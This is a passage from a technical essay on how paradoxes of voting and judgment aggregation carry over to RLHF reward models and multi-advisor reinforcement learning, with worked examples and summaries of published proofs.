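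The published version, *Only a dictatorship is efficient* (Benoît and Kornhauser, 2010), concludes that seat-by-seat procedures are efficient "only under extreme conditions". For example, majority voting is efficient with two seats, two candidates for each and an odd number of voters, because the two majorities overlap. Benoît and Kornhauser also report that choosing the candidate with the most first-place votes for each seat is efficient if all voters rank the seats in the same order of importance and would never give up their favourite for a more important seat to gain anything on less important ones. And if some complete set of winners would beat every other set in a head-to-head majority vote, a rule that always elects the majority's choice for each seat will elect that set. The example with YYY and NNN has no such set. A majority prefers YNN to NNN, another prefers YYN to YNN, and another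 YYY to YYN, but everyone prefers NNN to YYY.

The theorem shows that a bad result is possible but not how often one occurs. Benoît and Kornhauser point out that in an electorate of thousands or millions, almost every outcome is likely to be somebody's favourite, which means it can't be Pareto-dominated. They make an exception for bodies such as the US House of Representatives, whose 435 seats allow 2^435 outcomes even with only two parties.

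A policy resembles the House in this respect, with situations as seats and available actions as candidates. Thirty situations with two actions each allow more than a billion policies, far more than there are annotators. The theorem applies directly if a system chooses the action for each situation using only the annotators' rankings of the actions in that situation. Like the theorems on judgments, it does not apply directly to a neural network.

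### When a majority loses most of the votes

In 1976 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out a milder problem. Suppose five people vote on three proposals. Two vote YYY, and the others vote YNN, NYN and NNY. Each proposal passes three to two, but those last three voters, a majority, each lose on two of the three proposals.

The same ballots also illustrate Ostrogorski's paradox. If one party supports all three proposals, another opposes all three, and people vote for the party they agree with on more proposals, the opposing party wins three to two, although a majority disagrees with it on every proposal.

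Neither paradox means that nobody endorses the outcome, since two of the five voters get exactly what they wanted. The mathematician Carl Wagner's "rule of three-fourths" also gives a simple safeguard. If the winning side averages at least three quarters of the vote, a majority of voters can't each lose more than half the time. At most a quarter of all the individual votes are on the losing side, and such a majority would account for more than a quarter. The rule doesn't protect anyone from losing the one vote they care about most.

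### What linked preferences add

With separable preferences, a voter who supported at least one of the winners can't rank the overall outcome last, because replacing that winner would make it worse. When preferences are linked, every voter can rank the outcome last, as in Lacy and Niou's three-issue vote. With three candidates per seat, this can happen with only two seats. In another of Benoît and Kornhauser's examples, candidates A, B and C run for each seat, and the voters form four equal groups. The groups' favourite pairs are AA, AC, CB and BB, with the first seat listed first. A wins the first seat and B wins the second, each with half the votes, but all four groups can rank AB last.

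Linked preferences also make it hard to know how to vote. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, in *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, imagine a voter who wants longer prison sentences only if the state also builds new prisons. With both proposals on the same ballot, this voter must vote on longer sentences without knowing whether the new prisons will be approved.

Of the 24 ways to rank the four outcomes of two proposals, only eight are free of such links. With three proposals, 384 of the 40,320 rankings are free of them, or just under 1 per cent. These counts don't measure how many real voters have linked preferences, because people don't choose their rankings at random. As Brams and colleagues note, a voter who supports all three environmental measures on a ballot probably prefers more of them to fewer, whatever happens to the rest.

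Voters can still end up with a terrible outcome when they vote on one proposal at a time and learn each result before the next vote, even if they also know one another's preferences and plan ahead perfectly. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes*, by Xia, Conitzer and Lang, gives a construction in which this happens. Ten yes-or-no issues have 1,024 possible outcomes, and with at least 201 voters, the winner can be one that no voter ranks higher than seventh from the bottom. In that construction, every voter prefers the same 969 other outcomes to the winner.

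### What real ballots show

The best-known real case comes from California's general election of November 1990, which included 28 statewide propositions. Brams and colleagues examined records of about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County. Eleven propositions passed in the county and seventeen failed, and nobody had voted for that whole combination. The researchers call this "no great surprise". There are about 268 million ways to answer 28 yes-or-no questions, so more than 99 per cent of the combinations would have had no votes even if every ballot had been different.

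Real ballots were more concentrated than that. About 1.75 per cent of voters abstained on every proposition, 1.72 per cent voted no on all of them, and 0.29 per cent followed the *Los Angeles Times*'s recommendations exactly. Between 7 and 16 per cent of voters skipped any given proposition, which also made a perfect match less likely. The case therefore shows that when a vote has many parts, the outcome can easily match no one's ballot. It does not show that voters disliked the outcome, and the opposite combination got no votes either.

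Three environmental measures on the same ballot are more informative, because they allow only eight yes-or-no combinations. Voters in the county approved a forest measure and a parks bond but narrowly rejected a water bond (YNY). Only 5.9 per cent had voted for exactly that combination, which came fifth of the eight, while 25.8 per cent had voted YYY and 25.3 per cent NNN. Brams and colleagues consider the result a dubious compromise.

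But 5.9 per cent was 99,176 people. If they voted for what they wanted, the outcome was neither unmatched nor Pareto-dominated. YNY differs from the more popular YYY only on the water bond, which more people opposed than supported. Unless many voters' views on the water bond depended on the other two measures, YNY would probably have beaten YYY in a direct contest.

The other cases are milder still. In 1993 the US House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, although only 18 per cent of members voted for both. Thirty-six per cent supported only the trade agreement and 32 per cent only the budget. In 1980 voters elected a Republican president, a Republican Senate and a Democratic House. Brams and colleagues had no individual ballots for that election, so they treated each of 315 congressional districts as a voter. The winning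 combination came fourth of the eight possible combinations, with 14.3 per cent of the districts. In 1976, by the same method, the winning combination was also the most popular.

Most election results give only separate totals, which fit many different sets of ballots. Saari and Sieberg (2001), in *The Sum of the Parts Can Violate the Whole*, developed a geometric method for finding all the sets of ballots that fit given totals and for calculating how likely different patterns are. They trace the paradoxes to the information that separate counting loses. Suppose three voters pass each of three proposals by two to one. Those totals fit 27 sets of ballots, because any of the three voters could have cast the single "no" on each proposal. In six of them, each voter cast one "no", so nobody voted for the winning combination, YYY. In the other 21, at least one voter did.

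Some real votes may also have been incoherent. In 1846 the House considered paying for a territorial settlement with Mexico, with or without a ban on slavery in the new land. According to the political scientist William Riker's reconstruction of members' preferences, majorities preferred paying with the ban to paying without it, paying without it to doing nothing, and doing nothing to paying with the ban. If each comparison in this *Condorcet cycle* counts as a yes-or-no question, the majority answers form a combination that no member with a consistent ranking could hold. Brams and colleagues prove that every Condorcet cycle among people with consistent rankings is a case of their paradox. Members did not vote on these three comparisons directly, so the evidence for this cycle depends on Riker's reconstruction.

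### How often majorities contradict themselves

Nobody has good field data on how often the doctrinal paradox occurs. Courts and committees produce few cases and often keep individual judgments private. Researchers have calculated its likelihood from assumptions instead.

List did so in *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (2005). An earlier version, *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (2002), tabulates results for groups that judge two conditions and a conclusion that holds only if both conditions do. Each person accepts both conditions, only the first, only the second or neither, with fixed probabilities and independently of everyone else. Some of the results follow.

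| Both | Only first | Only second | Neither | Paradox with 3 people | With 51 | With 1,501 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 9% | 25% | 25% |
| 26% | 25% | 25% | 24% | 10% | 31% | 61% |
| 24% | 27% | 25% | 24% | 10% | 24% | 17% |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 1% | 22% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 55% | 20% | 20% | 5% | 13% | 24% | 0.01% |

Larger groups reflect the underlying probabilities more closely. If more than half the population accepts each condition but less than half accepts both, the chance of a paradox approaches 100% as the group grows. If less than half accepts either one of the conditions, or more than half accepts both, the chance approaches zero. A shift of one or two percentage points can decide which happens, although when support is close to half, even 1,501 people may be too few to make the result clear.

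List also considers judges who are right more often than not. Suppose both conditions hold, and each annotator judges each condition correctly 65 per cent of the time, with independent errors. Then about 65 per cent accept each condition, but only 42 per cent accept both. As annotators are added, it becomes almost certain that a majority will accept each condition but reject the pair. The paradox disappears in large groups if the annotators' accuracy on both conditions is above the square root of one half, about 71 per cent. For ten conditions that all hold, the threshold is about 93 per cent. When the paradox occurs here, the majority votes on the separate conditions are correct and the majority's overall verdict is wrong.

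Liu and Xia (2022), in *The Semi-random Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradoxes*, extend this to any number of conditions, any logical rule and any fixed voting thresholds. Each person can have different probabilities for the judgments they might make, drawn from a permitted range. An imaginary adversary chooses these probabilities to make a paradox as likely as possible, so they can be related across people in any way. Once the probabilities are set, people's judgments must be independent of each other, and every combination of judgments must have some minimum probability.

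Under these assumptions, the worst-case likelihood for a group of n people follows one of four patterns:

| Likelihood of a paradox | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Zero | No possible set of n votes produces a paradox. |
| Falls exponentially with n | A paradox is possible, but every average leaning that the adversary can create gives consistent results, however any ties fall. |
| Falls in proportion to 1/√n | Otherwise, if the conclusion just repeats or reverses one condition and has a matching threshold. |
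| Does not fall towards zero | All remaining cases. |

A paradox is impossible with a single voter. If each voter has a 64 to 70 per cent chance of accepting both of two required conditions, the likelihood of a paradox falls exponentially as the number of voters, n, grows. The 1/√n pattern depends on exact ties. Suppose the conclusion repeats one condition, but a tie counts as "yes" for the condition and "no" for the conclusion. Then only a tie can cause a contradiction. If everyone voted by tossing a coin, the probability of a tie would be about 8 per cent with 100 people and 0.8 per cent with 10,000.

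Ordinary rules with several conditions don't fit the 1/√n pattern. If a paradox is possible under such a rule, its worst-case likelihood either falls exponentially or doesn't fall towards zero. When an adversary tries to *prevent* a paradox, the likelihood follows the same four patterns, except that it falls exponentially if even one average leaning gives safely consistent results.

Recruiting more annotators therefore helps only if the population they come from has consistent majority views. If it doesn't, a larger sample reproduces the contradiction more reliably. The calculations also assume that annotators' judgments vary independently, which may be wrong when they work from the same misleading example.

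More annotators do make it less likely that *everyone* rejects the result. If each person has a 25 per cent chance of accepting both conditions, the chance that nobody does is about 4 per cent in a group of 11 and negligible in a group of 101. But this protection weakens quickly as the number of conditions grows. If there are ten conditions, and each annotator independently accepts each one with a probability of 60 per cent, the chance that nobody accepts all ten is about 55 per cent with 100 annotators and about 5 per cent with 500.

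## Proofs about reward models trained on pooled preferences

RLHF turns annotators' comparisons into one score for each response, instead of taking votes on yes-or-no questions. Scores always give a consistent ranking, which rules out the kind of contradiction that arose in the contract case. But the ranking could still put one response above another that every annotator likes better.

### How fitted scores reproduce a Borda count

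The usual formula for predicting an annotator's choice from the gap between two scores is the Bradley–Terry model. To fit the scores, developers minimise a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the formula's predictions match the annotators' labels. Each label that prefers response y to response y′ adds this amount to the loss:

log(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

The amount is 0.13 if y leads by two points, 0.69 if the scores are level, and 2.13 if y trails by two points.

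Suppose that every annotator compares every pair of responses, and that each response can have any score at all. The fitted scores then rank the responses by Borda count, that is, by how often they win. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof:

1. At the minimum, no small change to a response's score can lower the loss. By calculus, this means that the share of comparisons the formula predicts a response will win equals the share it actually wins.
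2. Count a response's comparison with itself as half a win, so that all responses face the same opponents. The predicted share then rises with the response's score, in the same way for every response.
3. A response that wins more comparisons must therefore have a higher score.

Suppose half the annotators rank four responses X, M, Z, Y, and the other half rank them Y, M, Z, X. M ties with X and with Y but always beats Z, so it wins two thirds of its comparisons. X and Y each win half, and Z wins a third. The fitted scores are about 0.53 for M, 0 for X and Y, and −0.53 for Z. M scores highest because every annotator ranks it second, even though none ranks it first. An agent that always gives M has an unmatched policy, but that policy is not Pareto-dominated, since every alternative is worse for at least half the annotators.

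When a reward model can score each response freely, it preserves unanimous preferences. If everyone prefers response A to response B, then A beats every other response C at least as often as B does, and A always beats B, so A has the higher Borda count.

### How a unanimous preference can lose

Real reward models have to score responses that nobody has judged, so they can't set each response's score independently. They compute scores from *features*, numbers that describe a response. In the simplest case the score is *linear*, a weighted sum of the features. Some developers build a linear reward model by removing a language model's last layer, using the outputs of the layer before it as features, and fitting the weights.

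Suppose the features are word count and a clarity rating out of 100. Annotators 1 and 2 value each response at its word count plus twice its clarity rating. Annotator 3 always prefers the shorter response.

| Response | Words | Clarity | Value to annotators 1 and 2 | Annotator 3's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 30 | 160 | 1 |
| Medium | 200 | 80 | 360 | 2 |
| Long | 300 | 80 | 460 | 3 |

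Long beats Medium, Medium beats Short, and Long beats Short, each by two votes to one. The best-fitting scores rise from Short to Medium to Long in equal steps of about 0.47. Going from Short to Medium adds 100 words and 50 points of clarity, while going from Medium to Long adds 100 words but no clarity. The steps can be equal only if the score depends entirely on length.

The reward model then scores two new responses, one with 200 words and a clarity of 90, the other with 300 words and a clarity of 30. All three annotators prefer the first, but the model scores the second 0.47 higher and predicts that about 61 per cent of people would choose it.

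Nobody had compared those two responses, but collecting more labels would not necessarily fix the problem. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that a fitted reward can reverse a unanimous preference even when that preference is in the training data. Their construction uses three responses arranged like Short, Medium and Long, plus a near-copy of each. Here one near-copy is enough: an edited version of Long, with 298 words and a clarity of 82. Annotators 1 and 2 value it at 462, and annotator 3 likes it better because it is shorter, so everyone prefers it to Long. Fitting a linear score to all six comparisons, with Short set at zero, gives 0.432 for Medium, 0.877 for the edited version and 0.887 for Long.

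The edited version would outrank Long only if a point of clarity counted for more than a word. Medium's lead over Short would then be at least 1.5 times Long's lead over Medium, although the votes were the same. That would raise the loss on the disputed comparisons but hardly lower it on the unanimous one, because the two versions of Long differ by only two words and two points of clarity. If the edited version had 290 words and a clarity of 90, the unanimous comparison would affect the fit more, and the fitted score would rank that version above Long.

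*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares the reward model's weights to a limited budget. When annotators disagree about a comparison, the loss penalizes a large reward gap in either direction, so disagreement keeps the weights small. Comparisons that occur often or involve large differences in features then have the most influence on how the fit uses the budget.

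### How far the theorem reaches

Ge and colleagues' theorem covers many losses, or ways of penalising a wrong order. Some gap between two scores must bring a lower penalty than a tie does. The penalty must also either be convex and never fall as the error grows, or be strictly convex. Convex means that each extra point of error adds at least as much penalty as the one before, and strictly convex means that it adds more. The Bradley–Terry loss meets these conditions, as do two common alternatives, the exponential and hinge losses. For any such loss, there are responses and annotators for which the best linear score reverses a unanimous preference. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the published proof, but the theorem still holds once the value is corrected.

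The theorem assumes that every annotator ranks every response and that a linear score could reproduce each annotator's ranking exactly, so the failure does not come from missing data or peculiar annotators.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem persists with more flexible scores, given by polynomials of any fixed degree. For degree d, they construct d(d + 1) + 2 responses, or eight for degree two. Two thirds of the annotators disagree with the other third about every pair except one. The responses are placed so that a linear function gives better scores than any other polynomial of that degree, yet it puts the unanimous pair in the wrong order. They prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer and limits on the size of their weights.

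These results mean that no fixed degree guarantees unanimity for every dataset. For any one dataset in which all the responses have different features, a polynomial of high enough degree can give each response its own score, so unanimity holds as it does for the Borda count. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the failure extends to transformers, the networks behind modern language models, when their architecture and the features they start from are fixed. None of these proofs covers the common case in which developers train the features along with the score.

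Complete agreement is also rare among hundreds of annotators. It is more plausible when the "voters" are a few written principles, the application Hollender and Kraiczy have in mind. If each principle ranks the responses, a response that is less helpful and more toxic than another could still get the higher reward.

Better-chosen training comparisons can help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that linear scores rank one response above another whenever every annotator prefers it, even for new responses, if the feature differences in the training comparisons are equally large and spread evenly across all directions. At least two annotators must also weigh the features in different proportions. Real datasets are not this even, and the guarantee can fail if the differences vary in size.

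Nasipuri and colleagues use the data as they are. They let each response's score depart from the linear formula and look for the smallest departures that respect unanimous and majority preferences. New responses have no such departures, so a second version of the method also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. On a dataset with separate labels for each annotator, the linear part violated 16.12 per cent fewer of these preferences than an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

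### From a wrong score to a wrong answer

A reversed pair of scores does not yet mean that an agent gives the worse response. Developers usually train the policy to earn a high reward while staying close to the language model they started from. Under ideal training, the probability of a response y becomes proportional to

(starting probability of y) × e^(β·r(y))

where a larger β means a stronger push towards high scores. Take the two new responses, whose scores differ by 0.47 in the wrong direction, and suppose they start out equally likely. With β = 1, the worse response becomes 1.6 times as likely as the better one. With β = 10, it becomes about 108 times as likely. If the starting model had produced the better response ten times as often, it would still be the more likely of the two at β = 1, but not at β = 10.

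It also matters where the reversed pair falls in the fitted ranking. In Ge and colleagues' own construction, the pair is near the bottom, so an agent that always gives the top-scoring response would give the majority's favourite, which is not Pareto-dominated. In the example with the edited response, the pair is at the top, so the agent would give Long. That policy is Pareto-dominated because all three annotators would prefer one that gave the edited version, though the margin is only two words and two points of clarity.

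### Condorcet cycles and Arrow's theorem

A single score also has to settle disagreements that majorities leave in a circle. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, has an example with three possible outputs:

| Share of annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
| 45% | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 1 |
| 25% | Output 3 | Output 1 | Output 2 |

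A majority of 55 per cent prefers output 1 to output 2, 75 per cent prefer output 2 to output 3, and 70 per cent prefer output 3 to output 1. This is a Condorcet cycle, although every annotator has a consistent ranking. No set of scores can agree with all three majorities. With free scores, Bradley–Terry puts output 2 first, output 3 second and output 1 last, which overrules the 55 per cent. The winner is still the first choice of 45 per cent of the annotators, so a cycle does not by itself produce a policy that nobody endorses. (A maximal lottery would avoid picking one winner by choosing among the three at random.)

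The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can meet four modest conditions for every possible set of individual rankings. Mishra applies the theorem to RLHF. With three or more options, the conditions are:

- *Pareto.* If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The group's ranking of two options does not depend on how people rank a third.
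- *Transitivity.* If the group ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- *No dictator.* No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Bradley–Terry with free scores violates independence. Suppose five annotators compare a poem and a story, and three prefer the poem, so it gets the higher score. Then the developers add a reworded story that everyone likes slightly less than the original. The three rank the poem first, the story second and the rewording third, while the other two rank the story first, the rewording second and the poem third. The story now wins seven of its ten comparisons and the poem wins six, so the story scores higher. If those two annotators had put the rewording last, the poem would have won eight and kept its lead. Each annotator's preference between the poem and the original story is the same in all three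 cases.

Halpern and colleagues point out that this weakness matters especially for language models, which produce many paraphrases of the same answer. An answer's score can then depend as much on how often it appears in the training data as on what people think of it. One repair is to give less weight to responses with many close neighbours, though somebody must still decide what counts as close.

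Mishra concludes from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule can align AI systems while treating all annotators equally. This is a fair warning against presenting any one rule as neutral, but the theorem does not show that every rule gives terrible results, or that any particular group of annotators' preferences will cause a problem. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) offers a more practical reading, treating the choice of which of the theorem's conditions to give up as a design decision that developers usually leave implicit. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, make that decision explicit by designing loss functions that imitate different voting rules.

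Mishra also applies a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen, which is closer to the question of endorsement. In Sen's example, a prudish person and a lewd one have a single copy of a scandalous novel. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let the lewd person read it. The lewd person would most like the prude to read it, and would least like it to go unread. If each person decides about their own reading, the prude declines and the lewd person reads the book, though both would have preferred the prude to read it. Giving two people control over their own private matters can therefore produce a Pareto-dominated result. Mishra concludes that RLHF cannot protect every user's private preferences. But the theorem shows only that no method can guarantee this for all possible preferences, and many people's preferences do not conflict in this way.

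### Richer features and irreducible disagreement

Coarse features can hide what annotators agree on, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows why richer features may not solve this problem. Features determine which responses a reward model can tell apart. Finer features let the model represent more of the annotators' preferences, but they can also expose cycles that no score can fit.

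In their smallest example, two thirds of annotators prefer the first of three responses to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. With only one yes-or-no feature, the first and third responses have the same value, so the model must give them the same score and predict an even split between them. Adding a second feature distinguishes all three. To predict each two-thirds majority, the model would then have to score each response about 0.69 higher than the one it beats. But the gaps around the cycle must add up to zero, so the best fit gives all three the same score.

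The researchers measure the *excess loss*, which is how much worse a model does than one that knows the annotators' choice probabilities perfectly. They prove that it equals the sum of two parts. The *embedding loss* comes from treating different responses as the same, and the *agreement cost* comes from forcing the preferences that remain visible into a single score. In the example, the excess loss is about 0.057 per comparison with either set of features, but it is all embedding loss with one feature and all agreement cost with two.

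Dong and colleagues also tested the idea on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgments of chatbot dialogues. As they increased the number of features, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number. But if a larger set of features contains everything in a smaller one, and the score can be any function of the features, adding features can't make the best possible fit worse, because the score doesn't have to depend on them. A rise in the total must therefore come from restrictions on the scores or from imperfect fitting. The firmer conclusion is that richer features cannot remove the part of the loss that comes from cycles among the annotators themselves.

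### Why RLHF may still work well

RLHF has produced very useful chatbots despite all these results. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on how companies collect labels. Usually only one annotator judges each pair of responses, because a second label for every pair would double the cost. The researchers assume that every pair has exactly one label and that each response's score can be set freely. Different people may label different pairs, and the labels may form cycles.

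Under these assumptions, they prove two properties that Bradley–Terry lacks in general. If one response wins all its comparisons, it gets the highest score, and if the labels fit a single ranking, the scores reproduce that ranking. With one label per pair, a response's Borda count is its number of wins, so a narrow victory counts as much as a unanimous one.

However, the "majority" in this result is a single annotator. If 60 per cent of people prefer the poem to the story, a randomly chosen annotator will pick the story 40 per cent of the time. The theorem guarantees that the reward model follows its labels, but not that those labels match what most people want. RLHF may also do well because annotators agree on many of the tasks.

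Unanimity can still fail under the one-label assumption. If the three labels for three responses form a cycle, all the scores are equal, even though the only person who compared the first response with the second preferred the first. Xiao and colleagues do not consider this serious, because no ranking can satisfy cyclic labels. For pairs with several labels, they propose recording only the majority's choice before fitting the scores. If every annotator ranks all the responses, this method respects unanimous preferences and gives the highest score to any response that beats all the others. In the earlier example, the poem would win again.

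That guarantee also depends on unconstrained scores. Ge and colleagues had already studied the same change for linear scores and found that it can still reverse a unanimous preference. They prove that this can happen with every linear method that uses only the direction of each majority. Their alternative fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the response with the most majority wins among those that a linear score can place next without reversing a unanimous preference.

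Xiao and colleagues also prove that standard RLHF fails a stronger test, which they call group preference matching. The test divides the annotators into groups whose preferences a single score can represent, and requires the policy to give each group's preferred mix of responses in proportion to the group's size. Of the annotators in the example, half ranked the responses X, M, Z, Y and half ranked them Y, M, Z, X. A policy that passes the test would give them X half the time and Y half the time, and would never give M, which Bradley–Terry scores highest.

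## Proofs about combining judgments step by step over time

A chatbot's reward model scores one finished response. An agent that books a trip or repairs a program takes many actions, and whether an early action is good depends on the later ones. When several people contribute to such an agent, anyone judging an early action has to assume something about who will choose the later ones.

### How a backup stitches two recordings

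A *Q-value*, written Q(s, a), is the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and follows a given policy afterwards. Most methods shrink later rewards by a *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later.

An agent can learn Q-values from single recorded steps. Suppose action a in situation s brought a reward r and led to situation s′. The agent then sets

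Q(s, a) = r + γ × (the highest Q-value of any action in s′)

This update is called a *Bellman backup*. Repeating it over all the recorded steps makes the value estimates for earlier situations reflect rewards that come much later. The resulting Q-values assume that the agent will take the best available action at every later step.

*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) contains a small graph in which Q-value backups produce stitching. In a simplified version, one recording goes from the north gate of a park to the central square and on to a café, where it earns a reward of 1. Another goes from the south gate to the square and on to a library, where it earns 2. All Q-values start at zero. After the first round of backups, "go to the café" has a value of 1 in the square and "go to the library" has a value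 of 2. In the second round, with a discount factor of 0.9, "go to the square" gets a value of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 at the north gate. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value will walk from the north gate to the library, although no recording contains that route.

The backup uses only the steps, regardless of which recording each came from or what the person who made the recording was trying to do. That is harmless if everyone wants the same thing and the description of the shared situation includes everything that matters later. In "collect, then publish", the description could leave out something that matters later.

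### When combining policies is safe

Suppose a single reward function scores several policies. In each situation, the agent looks up every policy's Q-value for every action and takes the action with the highest Q-value. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) calls this *generalized policy improvement* and proves that if the Q-values are exact, the combined policy is at least as good as every original policy from any starting situation. If no original policy is best in every situation, the combined policy does better than each of them in at least one situation.

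To see why, suppose the agent has just taken an action. It could let one of the old policies make all the remaining choices, or it could choose its next action by the rule and then follow whichever old policy had the highest Q-value for that action. The second option is at least as good, because the rule picks the action with the highest Q-value across all the old policies. The same argument applies at every later step, so an agent that always follows the rule does at least as well as one that follows any single old policy.

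Errors weaken the guarantee. If each Q-value may be wrong by up to ε, the combined policy can fall short of the best original by up to 2ε/(1 − γ). With errors of up to 0.1, the shortfall can reach 2 when γ = 0.9 and 20 when γ = 0.99.

This is the most favourable result for composite policies. If contributors share a goal and differ only in what they are good at, the combined policy may differ from everyone's own, but no contributor has a reason to prefer theirs. The contributors could originally have had different goals. Barreto and colleagues had in mind policies trained for other tasks, which the agent scores again using the new task's reward.

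The theorem does need a single reward for all the scoring. That premise fails when contributors want different things and each supplies Q-values based on their own reward. Taking the highest number then compares quantities with no common unit. If annotator B's numbers are ten times as large as annotator A's, B's Q-values may be the highest in every situation, and the guarantee will hold only for B.

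Barreto and colleagues also prove that if two rewards never differ by more than δ at any step, following the best policy for one loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) as measured by the other. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 10, so this limit is uninformative once δ reaches 0.5.

A developer could restore the premise by scoring every policy by the sum of A's and B's rewards. The combined policy would then have at least as high a total as A's policy or B's, so neither of those could be better than it for both people. This requires A and B to evaluate the same future, so that the value of A's policy is what A gets from it plus what B gets from it. Asking each person how good an action is for them and adding up the answers is simpler, but doesn't ensure that they evaluate the same future.

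### The illusion of control

The shortcut fails if each person answers as if they will choose all the later actions, an error called the *illusion of control*. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) studies this error in systems where several "advisors" send Q-values to an aggregator, which adds them up and picks the action with the highest total. The advisors are programs that each handle part of one task, not people. The mathematics is the same if each advisor has learned one person's reward, but applying it to annotators is an inference.

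Each advisor j learns with ordinary Bellman backups, using its own reward:

Qⱼ(s, a) = rⱼ + γ maxₐ′ Qⱼ(s′, a′)

Adding these up gives the total reward for the step plus γ times a *sum of maxima*, in which every advisor gets its favourite next action. But the agent can take only one next action, so the correct figure is a *maximum of sums*, the highest total that any single action can provide. The sum of maxima is never smaller, and it is larger whenever no single action is best for every advisor. The method therefore overvalues exactly the situations where the advisors disagree about what to do next.

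In the simplest example, an agent can stay where it is, go to contributor 1's goal or go to contributor 2's goal. Reaching either goal ends the run. Each goal is worth 1 to its owner and 0 to the other contributor, and γ is 0.9.

| Action | Contributor 1's Q-value | Contributor 2's Q-value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Go to goal 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go to goal 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

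Contributor 1 values staying at 0.9 because it assumes the agent will go to goal 1 at the next step, and contributor 2 makes the same assumption about goal 2. The agent stays, and since the values are the same at every later step, it stays forever and both contributors get nothing. Laroche and colleagues call this an *attractor*.

The policy is unmatched because neither contributor would have chosen to stay. It is incoherent because staying defeats the purpose for which both valued it. It is also weakly Pareto-dominated, since going to goal 1 would help contributor 1 without hurting contributor 2.

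If each contributor gets a little from the other's goal, the domination becomes strict, meaning that either goal would be better for both contributors than staying still. Suppose each values the other's goal at 0.1. Each goal then has a sum of 1.1 and staying still has 1.8, so the agent still doesn't move. It would make this mistake as long as each contributor valued the other's goal at less than 0.8.

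Laroche and colleagues compare the case with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it can't decide between food and water, but they point out that the problem doesn't depend on a tie. If goal 2 were worth 1.2 to its owner, staying would score 1.98 and still win, and adding randomness to the agent's choices would not help. In general, staying wins if γ(r₁ + r₂) is greater than both r₁ and r₂. More contributors make the problem worse. With ten people who each have a separate goal worth 1, staying scores 9, compared with 1 for each goal.

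An agent can also get stuck when it could have satisfied every advisor. Laroche and colleagues describe an agent with a wall to its south and a piece of fruit two steps away in each of the other three directions. A different advisor is responsible for each piece. Moving towards one piece takes the agent further from the other two, and the advisors' Q-values for that move add up to γ + 2γ³. Walking into the wall leaves the agent where it is, and the Q-values add up to 3γ². With γ = 0.9, the total is 2.43 for walking into the wall and 2.36 for moving towards a piece, so the agent walks into the wall indefinitely, even though it had time to collect all three pieces. The same happens whenever γ is between 0.5 and 1.

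Laroche and colleagues prove that attractors can't occur in a task if, for every advisor, no action is worse than wasting a turn. That may be true of a scheduler that divides its time among jobs, since working on one job leaves the others where they were. It is false of most navigation tasks, because a step towards one goal can be a step away from another. A low discount factor, γ, is a cruder protection. If every action is reversible and no reward is negative, attractors are impossible when γ is at most 1/(number of actions − 1). With four directions to move in, this limit is one third, which is so low that a reward ten steps away has almost no influence on the agent.

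### Judging the policy that the agent will follow

The remedy is for every contributor to evaluate the combined policy, including the choices they would not have made. The formula for Qⱼ then uses the action the aggregator will take in s′ instead of contributor j's favourite. Laroche and colleagues call this *empathic* planning and the ordinary kind *egocentric*.

In the two-goal example, suppose the agent currently stays forever. Both contributors value staying at 0, so going to either goal beats staying by 1 to 0. If the agent switches to goal 1, contributor 1 values one more turn of staying at 0.9, because goal 1 will follow, and contributor 2 values it at 0. Going straight to goal 1 still beats staying, by 1 to 0.9, so the agent has no reason to change again.

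Russell and Zimdars had already found the same remedy in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003). The agent reaches a policy that is optimal overall if each part of the system uses the Sarsa algorithm to learn from the actions the whole agent takes, but not if each part updates its value estimates by assuming the agent will take that part's own best action. Laroche and colleagues prove a similar result for empathic planning. When every advisor sees the full situation, the agent ends up with the policy that earns the highest weighted sum of rewards, and that policy can't be Pareto-dominated if every weight is positive.

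The guarantee doesn't cover advisors who see only part of the situation, a common setup because it makes learning faster. These advisors have to guess what the aggregator will do next, although the method never failed to settle in experiments by Laroche and colleagues. The guarantee also requires the contributors' rewards to be on a common scale, and somebody has to choose the weights. The policy with the highest sum may still give one contributor nothing, as goal 1 does for contributor 2.

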